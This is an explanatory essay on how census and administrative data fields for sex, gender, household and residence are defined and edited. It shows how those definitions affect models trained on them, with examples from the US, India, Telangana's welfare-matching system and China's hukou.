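In England and Wales, the question was unclear to some of the people who answered it. In the United States, federal agencies renamed a field after people had answered. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it policy to recognise two sexes, male and female. Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, then compared health datasets with archived copies to see what had changed by 25 March. They published the results in *The Lancet* under the title "Data manipulation within the US Federal Government", according to PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*.

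Nearly half of the 232 datasets in the sample had changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Version Drift*. Euronews (2025) reports that "sex" had replaced "gender" in 106 datasets. Only 15 of the altered datasets included a note about the change. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* reports that 89 altered datasets had changes to column headers or other categories, and about 25 had changes to descriptive text. The agencies have not explained the edits, so the link to the order is an inference, though the timing supports it. The sample may not represent all federal data, because many datasets had no archived copy.

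One of the altered datasets covers veterans' use of healthcare in 2021. It was published in 2022 and did not change until March 2025, when its "gender" column became "sex". Freilich and Kesselheim compared only the wording, so they did not check whether the values had changed. But renaming the column does not change what people were originally asked. If Vera had told the agency in 2021 that she was a woman, her row would still contain "F", which would now appear to be her sex.

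A model trained only on this file's codes would be unaffected, because the values would be the same under either name. Problems arise when people or programs rely on the name. A developer who wanted sex at birth for a model of prostate cancer might now choose this column, or merge it with a "sex" column copied from birth records. A language model given records as text would apply whatever it has learned about female bodies to anyone listed as "sex: female". And if the agency later began to record sex at birth under the same heading, Vera's entry would change to "M", and she would appear to have changed sex.

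The original term, "gender", was not always right either. In a quarter of the altered datasets, changing it to "sex" made the descriptions more consistent, because they already used "sex" for the same data elsewhere. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by changing every "sex" back to "gender". The right term depends on what the original form asked, and a log of changes would at least show which datasets to check.

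### A third code in India

India's 2011 census allowed a third answer in the sex field itself. Enumerators entered 1 for male, 2 for female and 3 for "other", and recorded about 488,000 people under code 3, or 0.04% of the population. That is roughly a tenth of the share that Scotland counted as trans.

The two figures measure different things. Code 3 was a residual category for anyone who wanted neither of the other answers, so it could include intersex people and members of India's hijra communities. Many trans men and women would have chosen 1 or 2 instead. About 55,000 of the people under code 3 were children younger than seven, so an adult must have answered for them. A model trained on these records would learn about people whose households were willing to give an enumerator this answer, and it could not use code 3 to estimate how many Indians are trans.

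### Whether models place gender on a single line

Most work on gender inside language models starts with two categories. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) subtracted the embedding of "he" from that of "she", did the same for pairs such as "woman" and "man", and combined the results into one "gender direction". Every word then has a position on a line from male to female.

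In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four newer language models with nine word pairs, then placed 470 first names on the line. In three of the models, a name's position on the line predicted whether it was mostly male or mostly female about as well as its entire embedding did, with accuracies between 71% and 81%. The positions also followed the share of women among people with each name in US Social Security data, so the models had learned real patterns in how Americans name boys and girls.

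The method starts from pairs of opposites, so it will return a line between them whatever else the model represents. The result therefore does not show that the models represent only two genders. The best single direction also accounted for only 32% to 42% of the variation in the word pairs. An and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent other identities.

Some later tools still make this assumption. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for making image generators fairer, states that "gender is binary" and builds its steering directions from 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man" and "a woman" in the same setting.

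Other experiments suggest that language models don't represent "male" and "female" as simple opposites. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch language model from scratch and used probes to look for gender in its embeddings. A probe using all 768 numbers in an embedding identified gender correctly about 92% of the time. Removing the most informative number made almost no difference, so the information was spread across many of them.

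Probes that used one number at a time recognised male words from many different numbers but female words from only a few. Klein and colleagues conclude that "male" works as a default and "female" as a more specific mark. The single-number results are weak support on their own, because a probe with little information may label most words male. In more convincing tests, the researchers gave the model sentences like "The woman is a director" and checked whether the embedding of the job title fell on the female side.

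| Job title in a sentence about a woman | Job done mostly by women | Job done mostly by men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral form | 60% | 9% |
| Form with a female ending | 97% | 83% |

The word "woman" had little effect on the model unless the job title also had a female ending. This probably comes from Dutch, where the neutral titles were historically male, rather than from any official form. The pattern may be weaker in more capable models. In three of the four that An and colleagues studied, a strongly male or female name mostly kept its gender whatever job the sentence mentioned.

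A direction can also capture less than its label suggests. *GRADIEND* (2025) trained a feature on "he" and "she" in several models and tested it on other gendered words. In most of the models, the feature generalized to those words to some extent, but in RoBERTa, an older language model, it seemed to apply only to the two pronouns.

Few researchers have looked for a third category. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) searched two models for separate sets of feminine, masculine and neutral neurons, the small units that make up a network. They then switched off two of the sets and asked the model to rewrite sentences in the remaining style. With the neutral set left on, neutral words became slightly more common in one of four tests, but stayed the same or became rarer in the others. With the feminine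 or masculine set left on, the matching words became more common in all four. "Neutral" here means wording such as "they" or "fisher", so the experiment tested how models avoid stating a gender, not how they represent people who are neither men nor women.

### People outside the two codes

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (*Gender Trouble in Language Models*, 2025) tested more directly how models treat such people. They gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of endings including "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". In every model, the most probable ending was either "a man" or "a woman". This result alone does not show an error, because most people with high testosterone are men.

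Several models gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the typical noun from a list of random nouns that included "windscreen" and "courthouse". A model that assigns a higher probability to "the person is courthouse" than to "the person is genderqueer" has probably not learned that "genderqueer" describes people. The models also linked transgender and nonbinary people more strongly with mental illness than with physical illness.

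Larger models tied gender to sex characteristics more strongly. The score that Hafner and colleagues used rose from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, the second largest. Part of this increase may be because larger models are better at predicting text in general, including common statements about sex.

Pronouns show a similar pattern. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) gave models sentences with neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" that some people use instead of "he" or "she". Nearly all the models tended to replace them with "he" or "she". Claude 3 and GPT-4 sometimes used "they", which at least does not assign a gender. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

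State records probably did not cause these results. English has two common singular pronouns for people, and novels, news and conversation mention men and women far more often than anyone else, so a model trained on no official text would probably learn much the same. The two codes have a clearer influence on research. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. Over 93% of the papers treated gender as binary, so most of these studies could not have found such errors.

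### Guessing gender from names, images and health records

Systems that guess gender from a name usually learn from lists that give each name's share of men and women. In the data that An and colleagues used, 59% of people called Ivory are female, so a system that labels every Ivory female will be wrong for 41% of them. It will also never label anyone nonbinary, because the list has only two codes.

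Language models may encode a person's gender only weakly. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes on the activations of a small Llama model to predict the gender of the name signed at the end of a prompt. The best probe was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Gender labels for photographs often come from people who judge by looking at the picture. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that these labels are more complete than people's own answers but much less accurate. A classifier trained on them learns how people appear to strangers, a fourth thing that a "gender" column might contain. Models may also fall back on a default when an image is ambiguous. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that the default was male. Adding a "female" direction inside the model switched its answer to female, while adding a random direction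 of the same kind did not.

The problem is harder for health researchers trying to find trans patients whose records don't state their gender identity. *When algorithms infer gender* describes programs that search for diagnosis codes, including outdated ones such as "trans-sexualism with heterosexual history". Clinics often record gender identity only in psychiatry, endocrinology or specialist gender services, so these programs will tend to miss trans people who did not seek treatment there.

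### Arguments over a two-value field

The case for a two-value sex field is strongest in medicine. In *Sex differences research is important!*, Becker and Ahmed (2025) argue that scientists need to study sex differences to improve everyone's health. They also note that the federal campaign against "gender ideology" had the odd effect of removing the National Institutes of Health's web pages on how to study sex as a biological variable.

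Keeping the field with the same two answers also lets statisticians compare deaths, wages or schooling over many decades. A simple question is less likely to confuse people, and the English and Welsh results show how badly a little confusion can distort the figures for a small group.

Critics reply that two values are too few even for medicine. Zwickl and Cheung (2026) argue in *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research* that collecting only sex or only gender hides differences between trans people and others. Hormone therapy may change a person's risk of heart disease, autoimmune disease and some cancers. If Vera takes oestrogen, a model would not get her risks right from either "M" or "F".

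The two sides disagree mainly about whether the sex field should be the only one. An office can keep a two-value field for sex at birth, define it clearly, and ask about gender separately. This continues the old data series and lets a model learn from both answers. The drawback is that a mistake in either answer can make someone look trans. In Canada's 2021 census, 0.33% of people gave different answers about their sex and their gender. If one person in 1,000 ticked the wrong box on one of the two questions, those mistakes would account for nearly a third of that group.

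## The household field

Caste, race and sex are answers about one person. "Household" can be an answer too, as when a census lists someone as the householder's daughter, but it also decides the unit of the record. If a statistical office redefines the household, the number of entries in its files changes, and so do their average size and wealth, even if everyone goes on living as before. (China's household registration, despite its name, mostly concerns where a person officially lives.)

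### Four tests for a household

Most definitions of a household combine some of four tests: whether people share a dwelling, eat together, share a budget or recognise the same head. The United States uses the dwelling, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Subject Definitions* defines a household as everyone who occupies a housing unit, including lodgers and live-in employees. Under an older definition in *Current Population Survey (CPS)*, a guide from the National Center for Education Statistics, people had separate quarters only if they did not "live and eat" with others in the building.

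The tests can give different results for the same people. Moussa, an invented farmer and widower, lives in a compound with his son Adama, Adama's wife and their four children. The seven of them eat together and live off the farm. The wife and three children of Moussa's other son, Bakary, also live in the compound but cook for themselves. Bakary works in the capital for ten months a year and supports them with his wages. Everyone treats Moussa as the head.

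| Test | Households | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dwelling | 1 | 11 |
| Shared meals | 2 | 7 and 4 |
| Shared budget | 2 | 7 and 5 |
| Same head | 1 | 12 |

Suppose Moussa owns six cattle. Two of the tests produce one large household with six cattle. The other two produce one household with six cattle and another with none. A model trained to predict poverty might well classify the household with no cattle as poor. Under the test for shared meals, Bakary's wife would also count as the head of a household.

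In *Do household definitions matter in survey design?*, Beaman and Dillon (2012) randomly varied which of four household definitions a survey in Mali used. Adding conditions to the definition increased the reported household size, although one would expect extra conditions to exclude people. Respondents may have taken a phrase about eating or working together as a reminder of whom to include.

Definitions that stressed common consumption or joint production also gave higher figures for a household's total assets and consumption than open-ended definitions did. The figures per adult equivalent, a measure that counts a child as a fraction of an adult, did not rise. For farm production, the totals were similar but the amounts per adult equivalent differed. This could happen if a definition added people to a household but no fields.

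Beaman and Dillon assigned the definitions at random, so the differences must come from the wording. A model trained on household totals from two surveys with different definitions could learn that one set of families was richer when only the definitions differed. Using amounts per person would remove this error for assets and consumption but could introduce one for production.

### From "head" to "householder"

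The American census used to require a household to have a head as well as a dwelling. In 1960 and 1970, only the husband in a married couple could be the "Head of the Household". The Population Reference Bureau's article *What Is a Household?* notes that the forms offered the answer "Wife of Head" but not "Husband of Head".

In 1976 a group of social scientists complained that the term "head of household" suggested "which person rules the roost", as Folbre and Abel recount in *Women's Work and Women's Households*. Presser's *Decapitating the U.S. Census Bureau's "Head of Household"* (1998) describes the feminist campaign that got the Census Bureau to drop the term. The campaign objected, among other things, that the Bureau had assumed a structure of authority within families without measuring it.

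From 1980 the census form asked for "Person 1", someone in whose name the home was owned or rented. The Bureau called this person the householder, and either spouse could now fill the role. A model trained on older records would have no examples of a wife heading a household that included her husband, because the form did not allow it.

The choice of householder still affects how the Bureau classifies a family. Suppose Ines moves in full-time with Daniel and his daughter in the United States. If Daniel is the householder, the Bureau classifies them as a single-parent family household with an unmarried partner. If Ines is the householder, it classifies them as a "nonfamily household", because neither Daniel nor his daughter is related to her by birth, marriage or adoption. PRB calls the choice between partners arbitrary and notes that the 2020 census did nothing to make the results more consistent.

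### Changing the answers of same-sex couples

The census form had no option for an unmarried partner until 1990, and no separate options for same-sex couples until 2020. In the meantime, the Census Bureau used edit rules to change the answers of people who reported being married to someone of the same sex.

The table shows the Bureau's rules applied to two invented couples. Ruth and Joan are women who described themselves as married. Carol, a householder, is married to Peter but ticked "female" for him by mistake. The Bureau sets out the rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Same-Sex Couple Households* and in a timeline, *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households*.

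| Census | Answer the Bureau changed | Ruth and Joan in the data | Carol and Peter in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The partner's sex | A husband and wife | A husband and wife |
| 2000 and 2010 | "Spouse", to "unmarried partner" | Two unmarried women | Two unmarried women |
| 2020 | Neither | Two married women | A couple with conflicting answers |

The Bureau stopped changing "spouse" to "unmarried partner" in the American Community Survey in 2013, in the Survey of Income and Program Participation in 2014, and in the American Housing Survey and the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey in 2019. Same-sex couples could marry in Massachusetts from 2004, but the Bureau went on recording them as unmarried, as O'Connell and Lofquist point out in *Counting Same-Sex Couples* (2009).

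*Unbinding the Ties* (Fields and Clark 1999), a working paper by Bureau staff, gives two reasons for the edits. American law defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and the Bureau had designed many of its tables on that assumption. A table of male householders, for instance, might show how many children their spouses had borne. The Bureau also wanted the numbers of husbands and wives in its tables to match.

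Fields and Clark used unedited forms from a 1998 rehearsal for the census to see which couples the 2000 rule would combine. In Sacramento, California, 360 same-sex couples reported being married and 819 reported being unmarried partners. In and around Columbia, South Carolina, 849 reported being married and 326 reported being unmarried partners. About half of the married couples had children living with them, compared with at most 22% of the unmarried couples. Fields and Clark concluded that the rule merged two different groups.

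Many of the "married" couples were probably like Carol and Peter. They made up 0.7% of all married couples in Sacramento and 0.8% in South Carolina, about what one would expect if roughly one couple in 130 ticked the wrong box wherever they lived. Same-sex couples' share of unmarried partners differed far more, at 11.4% in Sacramento and 4.3% in South Carolina.

The 2010 census had the same problem on a larger scale. It originally counted 349,377 same-sex married couples, but the Bureau later estimated that 62% of them were probably opposite-sex couples, compared with 7% of the same-sex unmarried partners. The edit used in 2000 and 2010 therefore hid real same-sex marriages and turned many husbands and wives into unmarried same-sex couples. The 1990 rule happened to correct such errors, but it erased couples like Ruth and Joan. The 2020 form lets the Bureau catch such an error, because Carol's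 answer of "opposite-sex husband/wife/spouse" would conflict with the two sexes she marked.

A model trained on the edited files could learn that same-sex couples never marry. Its training data would also change abruptly when the editing stopped. The Current Population Survey's family tables first included same-sex couples in 2019, when they showed 543,000 married same-sex couples.

### The relationship field in the Adult dataset

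Edited household records reached machine learning through Adult, a dataset with 48,842 rows, each describing one person. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used the dataset. Its documentation listed its source only as the "1994 Census database". Ding and colleagues traced it to the 1994 Current Population Survey by matching its columns one at a time to the survey's variables.

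The survey collected data by household, but Adult has no household number, so husbands can't be matched to their wives. The only household information left is in the "relationship" column. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists six values for it: Wife, Husband, Own-child, Other-relative, Not-in-family and Unmarried. These overlap, since a single woman living with her parents is both an "own child" and unmarried.

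Ding and colleagues proposed a replacement, ACSIncome, built from the American Community Survey. The 2018 version covers 1.66 million people, and its relationship field has 18 values. The table compares the relationships that can be recorded in the two datasets.

| Family | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried couple | No value for a partner | "Unmarried partner", for one of the two |
| Two married women | No value, and the survey would have changed one woman's sex | "Husband/wife" for one of them, without her spouse's sex |
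| Stepchild or adopted child | Not distinguished from a biological child | Separate values |
| Foster child | No value | "Foster child" |
| Partner's child | No value | "Other nonrelative", if the householder is not the parent |

The date of the data partly explains the first row, because the Current Population Survey did not add "unmarried partner" until 1995. Because of the edit in the second row, a few of the "husbands" in Adult may be women who told an interviewer they were married to a woman, and analysts cannot identify them.

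ACSIncome can record Ines as Daniel's unmarried partner, but it would record Daniel as "reference person", just as it would a man without a partner. Like Adult, ACSIncome does not link people who live together. More relationship categories therefore help with only one partner in each couple, while a household number would help with both.

Ding and colleagues' main objection to Adult was its income threshold. In 1994, 76% of people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore be accurate for women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A simple model was right for 92.7% of the women in Adult but only 85% of people overall, although models are usually less accurate for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the gaps between groups changed, and so did how well three methods reduced them.

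ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold by default so that it can stand in for Adult, but users can change it. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) is one of the papers that use ACSIncome. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the longer list of relationships affects a model's predictions. An easy test would be to merge the 18 values into Adult's six and train the same model on both versions.

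### What language models remember of Adult

Adult also appears in the text language models are trained on, because tutorials and programming notebooks often print its opening rows. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the dataset OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised. Both models could list its columns and their possible values, and could continue the file word for word when given its first few rows. Neither could do this when given rows from a random place in the file, so there was no evidence that they had memorised the whole table. They had memorised some smaller datasets almost completely, including one on the passengers of the *Titanic*.

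The models showed no sign of having memorised the ACSIncome data, which came from a 2022 survey. Four of five models with publicly available weights could also continue Adult's opening rows. The most recent of them, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Larger models tend to memorise more, so current ones may have memorised more of Adult.

Bordt and colleagues then gave 20 examples from each dataset to GPT-4 and asked it to predict other people's incomes. They repeated the test with the data in altered formats.

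| Format | Adult, % correct | ACSIncome, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 78 |
| Some digits slightly changed | 81 | 78 |
| Columns and values reworded | 79 | 77 |
| Names removed, values turned into numbers | 63 | 57 |

Changing digits should lower a model's accuracy if it is recalling memorized rows. This change cut GPT-4's accuracy on the *Titanic* data from 96% to 82% but made no difference on Adult. Removing the words made a large difference on both income datasets. GPT-4 was evidently relying on associations with words such as "Husband" or the names of occupations, many of which it would have learned from other text.

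A model may also be able to reproduce Adult's six relationship values without describing families in those terms. Bordt and colleagues did not test whether the list affects how a model describes people. A researcher could test this by asking a model to state the relationships in Ines and Daniel's home, with and without Adult's column names in the prompt, and checking whether it stops describing Ines as a partner when the names are included.

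### How Samagra Vedika links records to families

Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a household record to decide who can buy subsidised food. The state issues a food security card to the oldest woman in a family. A family qualifies only if its income is below a limit, nobody in it has a regular job or a business such as a shop, and it does not own a four-wheeled vehicle.

In 2016 the state began checking these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases. The databases have no shared identifier and often spell names differently, as in "Murali" and "Muralee". The system therefore uses entity resolution, a technique for finding records that refer to the same person or household. Amnesty International (2024) describes three steps:

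1. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that can't match and groups similar ones, to limit the number of comparisons.
2. It compares the names, addresses and dates of birth in each remaining pair, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely they are to match.
3. It clusters the matching records into a single profile.

If a profile appears to break one of the conditions, the system marks the claimant as ineligible. Officials may overrule it but have to give reasons and evidence.

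Bismillah Bee, a widow of 67, lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house in Hyderabad. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Officials had cancelled the family's card in 2016, and in 2021 they refused to renew it because of the car. Bee found the car's real owner, and the officials accepted that the system had made a mistake. They then told her that the family's income was too high, which the investigation found to be untrue. Another applicant, Maher Bee, also lost her claim over a car that her family did not own. Her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive.

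### The scale of the errors and the state's defence

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. Chowdhury (2022) reports in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* that in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered officials to visit families to check the cancelled cards, and told the state that this was "not a luxury litigation". The state had used 17 parameters to select cards for cancellation, according to the Deccan Herald.

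By July 2022, families had submitted 491,899 applications for a check. Officials had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center's article concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, but the figure covers only people who applied. Families who had moved away or knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, while some eligible families may not have known they could apply. The share of all cancelled cards that were wrongly rejected could therefore be lower or higher. Some of the cancellations also predate the system.

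The state had said that it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. If 5% of the 1.9 million cancellations were based on a wrong link, about 95,000 families would have lost their cards by mistake.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology, defended Samagra Vedika by saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that several departments had found the system highly accurate. The complaint about corruption is plausible, since India's welfare schemes have a long history of officials diverting supplies. But the state refused to release the source code, saying that Posidex, the company behind the software, had rights over the code. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but gave up because it could not get access.

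The state also claimed that the system "never misses the right match". A matcher can do this by accepting weaker resemblances, but then it will link more people to other people's cars. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, argues that governments have a reason to accept this trade-off, because they must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

In November 2023 the High Court of Telangana found Maher Bee eligible for a card. The Reporters' Collective, which took part in the investigation, says the court ruled for two petitioners, but both had to wait until the state issued new cards. The state used the same system to screen the applications it invited in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). By July 2026, 10.5 million cards covered 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory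 by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). The chief minister launched a version with QR codes the following month.

### Wrong matches and wrong households

The rickshaw puller's case was a matching error, but the definition of a family made it worse, because one wrong link to a car disqualifies everyone on the card. If each person independently has a 1% chance of a wrong link, a family of three has about a 3% chance of at least one, and a family of 13 has about a 12% chance. Large families therefore face a higher risk even if the matcher is equally accurate for every individual.

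Even if every match were correct, other errors would remain. Suppose a widow lives with a son who owns a taxi and keeps his earnings to himself, and the system correctly links the taxi to him. She loses her food if a family is everyone under one roof, but keeps it if a family is everyone who shares a budget. The scheme's rules support both definitions, because they also give access to single women "with no family support", which is closer to a test of shared budgets. The second reason officials gave Bismillah Bee also depends on the definition, since her family's total income depends on which of her 12 relatives belong to it.

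Better matching would not help the widow, and it could exclude more people like her by finding more sons with taxis. Most documented exclusions are matching errors, which a claimant can prove by finding the car's real owner. Nobody has counted the errors that come from the definition of a household. The checks that the Supreme Court ordered could not reveal them, because the officials who visited families applied the same definition. To count them, researchers could visit a sample of rejected families, record who shares meals and money with whom, and work out how many would qualify under each definition.

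## The residence field

Once a statistical office has decided who belongs to a household, it uses a rule to enter one place for each person in the residence field. Different rules can give different places, which is why Ines is recorded in the city in her country's census and in the village in its population register.

Most offices record where people slept on census night, where they usually live, or where they are legally registered. The table applies these rules to two invented people. Wei works in a coastal city and sleeps in his factory's dormitory for eleven months of the year. He is still registered in the inland village where he grew up, and on census night he is at a wedding in another town. Frank comes from a large city and is serving five years in a prison in a farming county. His country's register lists prisoners at their last home address.

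| Rule | Wei | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Slept there on census night | the town with the wedding | the prison |
| Usually lives there | the coastal city | the prison |
| Has legal registration there | the inland village | his home city |

Counting people where they are on census night is the easiest rule to apply, but it inflates the population of a holiday resort in high season. Usual residence is a better guide to who needs buses and schools, though an office has to decide what "usually" means for people who move around. Registration shows which local government owes a person services, but it goes out of date when people move without telling anyone. A data file could label any of the three "residence". A model trained on registered addresses would learn that Wei, a factory worker, lives in a farming area.

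### "Usual residence" from 1790 to 2020

The United States census has used the second rule since its first count. The Census Bureau traces it to an act of 1 March 1790, which told officials to count people by their "usual place of abode". That phrase does not settle every case, so the Bureau writes more specific criteria for each census, including for groups such as students, prisoners and foreign citizens. These criteria have changed while the name "usual residence" has stayed the same.

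Before 1970, except in 1900, the government did not count federal staff stationed overseas in any state's population when it divided seats in the House of Representatives. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, the Census Bureau assigned members of the armed forces overseas to their "home of record", the state they had named when they joined. In 1990 it did the same for all overseas employees of the Defense Department. Massachusetts lost a House seat to Washington state as a result, and sued.

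The Supreme Court sided with the Bureau in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). It held that usual residence "can mean more than mere physical presence" and can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". A soldier from Ohio could therefore have a usual residence in Ohio while living in Germany.

The 2020 census counted foreign citizens living in the country at the home where they lived and slept most of the time. It did not count those visiting on holiday or business. The criteria were the same whether or not a person was in the country legally.

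### Prisoners in local figures

The Bureau counts soldiers abroad in the place they have ties to, but it counts prisoners where they sleep, so Frank would count as a resident of the farming county. This can greatly change the county's figures. In an invented example, 8,000 people live in the county outside the prison, and the prison holds 2,000 men from elsewhere, half of them black.

| | Without the prisoners | With the prisoners |
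|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Male | 50% | 60% |
| Black | 5% | 14% |
| Burglaries per 1,000 residents | 25 | 20 |

A model that used these totals would overestimate how safe and diverse the county is for people outside prison. The surname method for guessing race would also overestimate the chance that a local mortgage applicant is black, because the totals include 1,000 imprisoned black men who can't realistically buy a house there.

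The count affects elections too. If the county divides itself into four districts of 2,500 people, one of them could contain the prison and only 500 other residents. Most states do not let people vote while they are in prison for a serious crime, so those 500 residents would have as much say as 2,500 in another district. Frank's old neighbourhood loses one resident in the count, and a district that many prisoners come from could lose enough to affect its representation.

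Counting prisoners at the prison makes some sense, since Frank will live there for five years and the county has to supply the building with water and roads. But he can't use the county's schools or buses, and he will probably leave the county when his sentence ends. Some states count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing voting districts, which suits that purpose and leaves the census unchanged. A developer who combines census totals with those states' redistricting files would have two different populations for the same county.

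### The residence half of the 2026 proposal

The rule that would remove race from the 2030 census would also redefine usual residence. *The proposal* (2026), by three census experts on the site Hands Off Our Census, sets out the wording. A person's usual residence would be where they had "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April, and it should match their tax records. Foreign citizens would count towards House seats only if they were also American citizens or permanent residents (green card holders). International students, people on work visas and many refugees would not count.

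The table compares the old and new criteria for four invented cases.

| Person | Earlier criteria | Later criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier from Ohio, stationed in Asia | 1960: no state | 1970: Ohio |
| Indian engineer, six years in Texas on a work visa | 2020: Texas | 2030, as proposed: no state |
| Retired couple, in Florida from November to March and in Michigan for the rest of the year | 2020: Michigan | 2030, as proposed: Florida |
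| Nurse who moved from Utah to Nevada on 1 March | 2020: Nevada | 2030, as proposed: Utah |

The proposed definition can give conflicting answers for the retired couple. They spend almost the whole winter period in Florida, but if they pay their taxes from Michigan, their tax records place them in Michigan. The nurse spends 57 days of the period in Utah and 32 in Nevada, so she would be counted in Utah even though she had left a month before census day.

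The Census Bureau mainly argues that usual residence has always needed interpretation, and that the Supreme Court accepted allegiance as part of it. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) reports the related claim that people in the country illegally are not "true inhabitants". The Florida Attorney General goes further, arguing in a petition to the Bureau that the existing definition contradicts the Constitution by including people who are in the country unlawfully or lack allegiance to the United States.

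Opponents point to the Fourteenth Amendment, which bases House seats on the "whole number of persons in each State". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, notes that the proposal would exclude many people who live in the country lawfully. News From The States adds that the amendment does not mention immigration status. Its one stated exception is for Native Americans "not taxed", whom the census did not count until 1940, according to Kermis and Shawber's *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial* (2026).

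*Franklin* only partly supports the Bureau. In that case the Bureau used allegiance to include people who were abroad but had kept their ties to a state, whereas it now wants to use allegiance to exclude people who have lived in a state for years. The court's wording leaves the Bureau a lot of discretion, but the judges did not have to decide whether the Bureau could use it to exclude residents.

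Other objections concern accuracy. Federal law requires the census to count people as of a single date, but the proposal would use a three-month period. The Bureau also asked for comments on a possible question about legal status. MALDEF expects the changes to worsen the undercount of Latinos, and experts writing for Hands Off Our Census expect some households that include citizens to stop responding. The National Association of Counties' *2030 Decennial Census Proposed Rule* (2026) warns that counties could lose federal funds. Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that some Republicans expect the new count to help their party when states redraw districts.

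The rule has not taken effect. Six former Bureau directors were among those who commented, according to The Census Project. If the Bureau adopts the rule unchanged, a model trained on the 2020 and 2030 totals could learn that retired people had left Michigan for good and that immigrant districts had emptied, even if nobody had changed how they lived.

### What remains of China's household registration

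China relies much more on legal registration. Its household registration system, hukou, assigns every citizen at birth to a locality, usually where their parents are registered. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing's Hukou Reform Is Not Welfare-Oriented*, trace its present form to regulations of 1958. The regulations also classified everyone as "agricultural" or "non-agricultural" and required people to get permission before moving from the countryside to a city.

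Registration type could determine whether a person survived the famine of 1959 to 1961. People with urban registration received state grain rations. Those with rural registration had no comparable entitlement, and the rules stopped them from leaving to look for food. Most of the tens of millions who died were rural.

The government loosened the system over the following decades. From 1984 it let peasants settle in market towns, and in 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, abolished the distinction between agricultural and non-agricultural registration but kept the place of registration in each entry. On 1 November 2025, nearly 360 million people, over a quarter of the population, were living outside the area where they were registered.

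In May 2026 the State Council told local governments to provide basic services to residents wherever they have their registration. Wei could now join the employee pension scheme in his coastal city and send a child to school there. Nye and Sun argue that this widens access but leaves the value of the benefits unequal:

- **Pensions.** In 2022 the average monthly pension was about 205 yuan in the scheme for urban and rural residents, and 3,600 yuan in the scheme for urban employees. A worker who has paid in across several provinces draws the pension in the province of registration, unless he has contributed for ten years somewhere else.
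- **Medical care.** If Wei has his insurance in his home county and falls ill in the city, the county's lower reimbursement rate applies.
- **University.** Exam papers, pass marks and admission quotas still depend on the province of registration. In Beijing, most children without local registration can sit only the exam for vocational colleges.

Changing registration has become much easier in most cities. Nye and Sun cite a study of 332 cities in which an index of barriers to changing it fell from 98.8% in 1999 to 12.6% in 2024. But nine cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, still scored above 50%, and they took in more than a third of the people who moved between provinces in 2020.

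The place of registration could therefore be useful to a model trained on Chinese records long after the type had disappeared, but the model could misinterpret the reason. Li (2026) notes in *Stratification of the Elite* that people who manage to switch from rural to urban registration are not a random selection of migrants. If they were better educated before they switched, and the file held only their current status, a model would wrongly attribute their earlier advantages to urban registration.

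### Testing language models for bias by hukou

Language models learn about hukou from texts that conflict on whether it still matters. Jacobin's *China's Hukou System Is Stubbornly Resistant to Reform* (2026) describes decades of premature announcements that the system was ending. Three decades after the *South China Morning Post* announced the end of hukou, the state-run *Global Times* was still asking whether it was disappearing.

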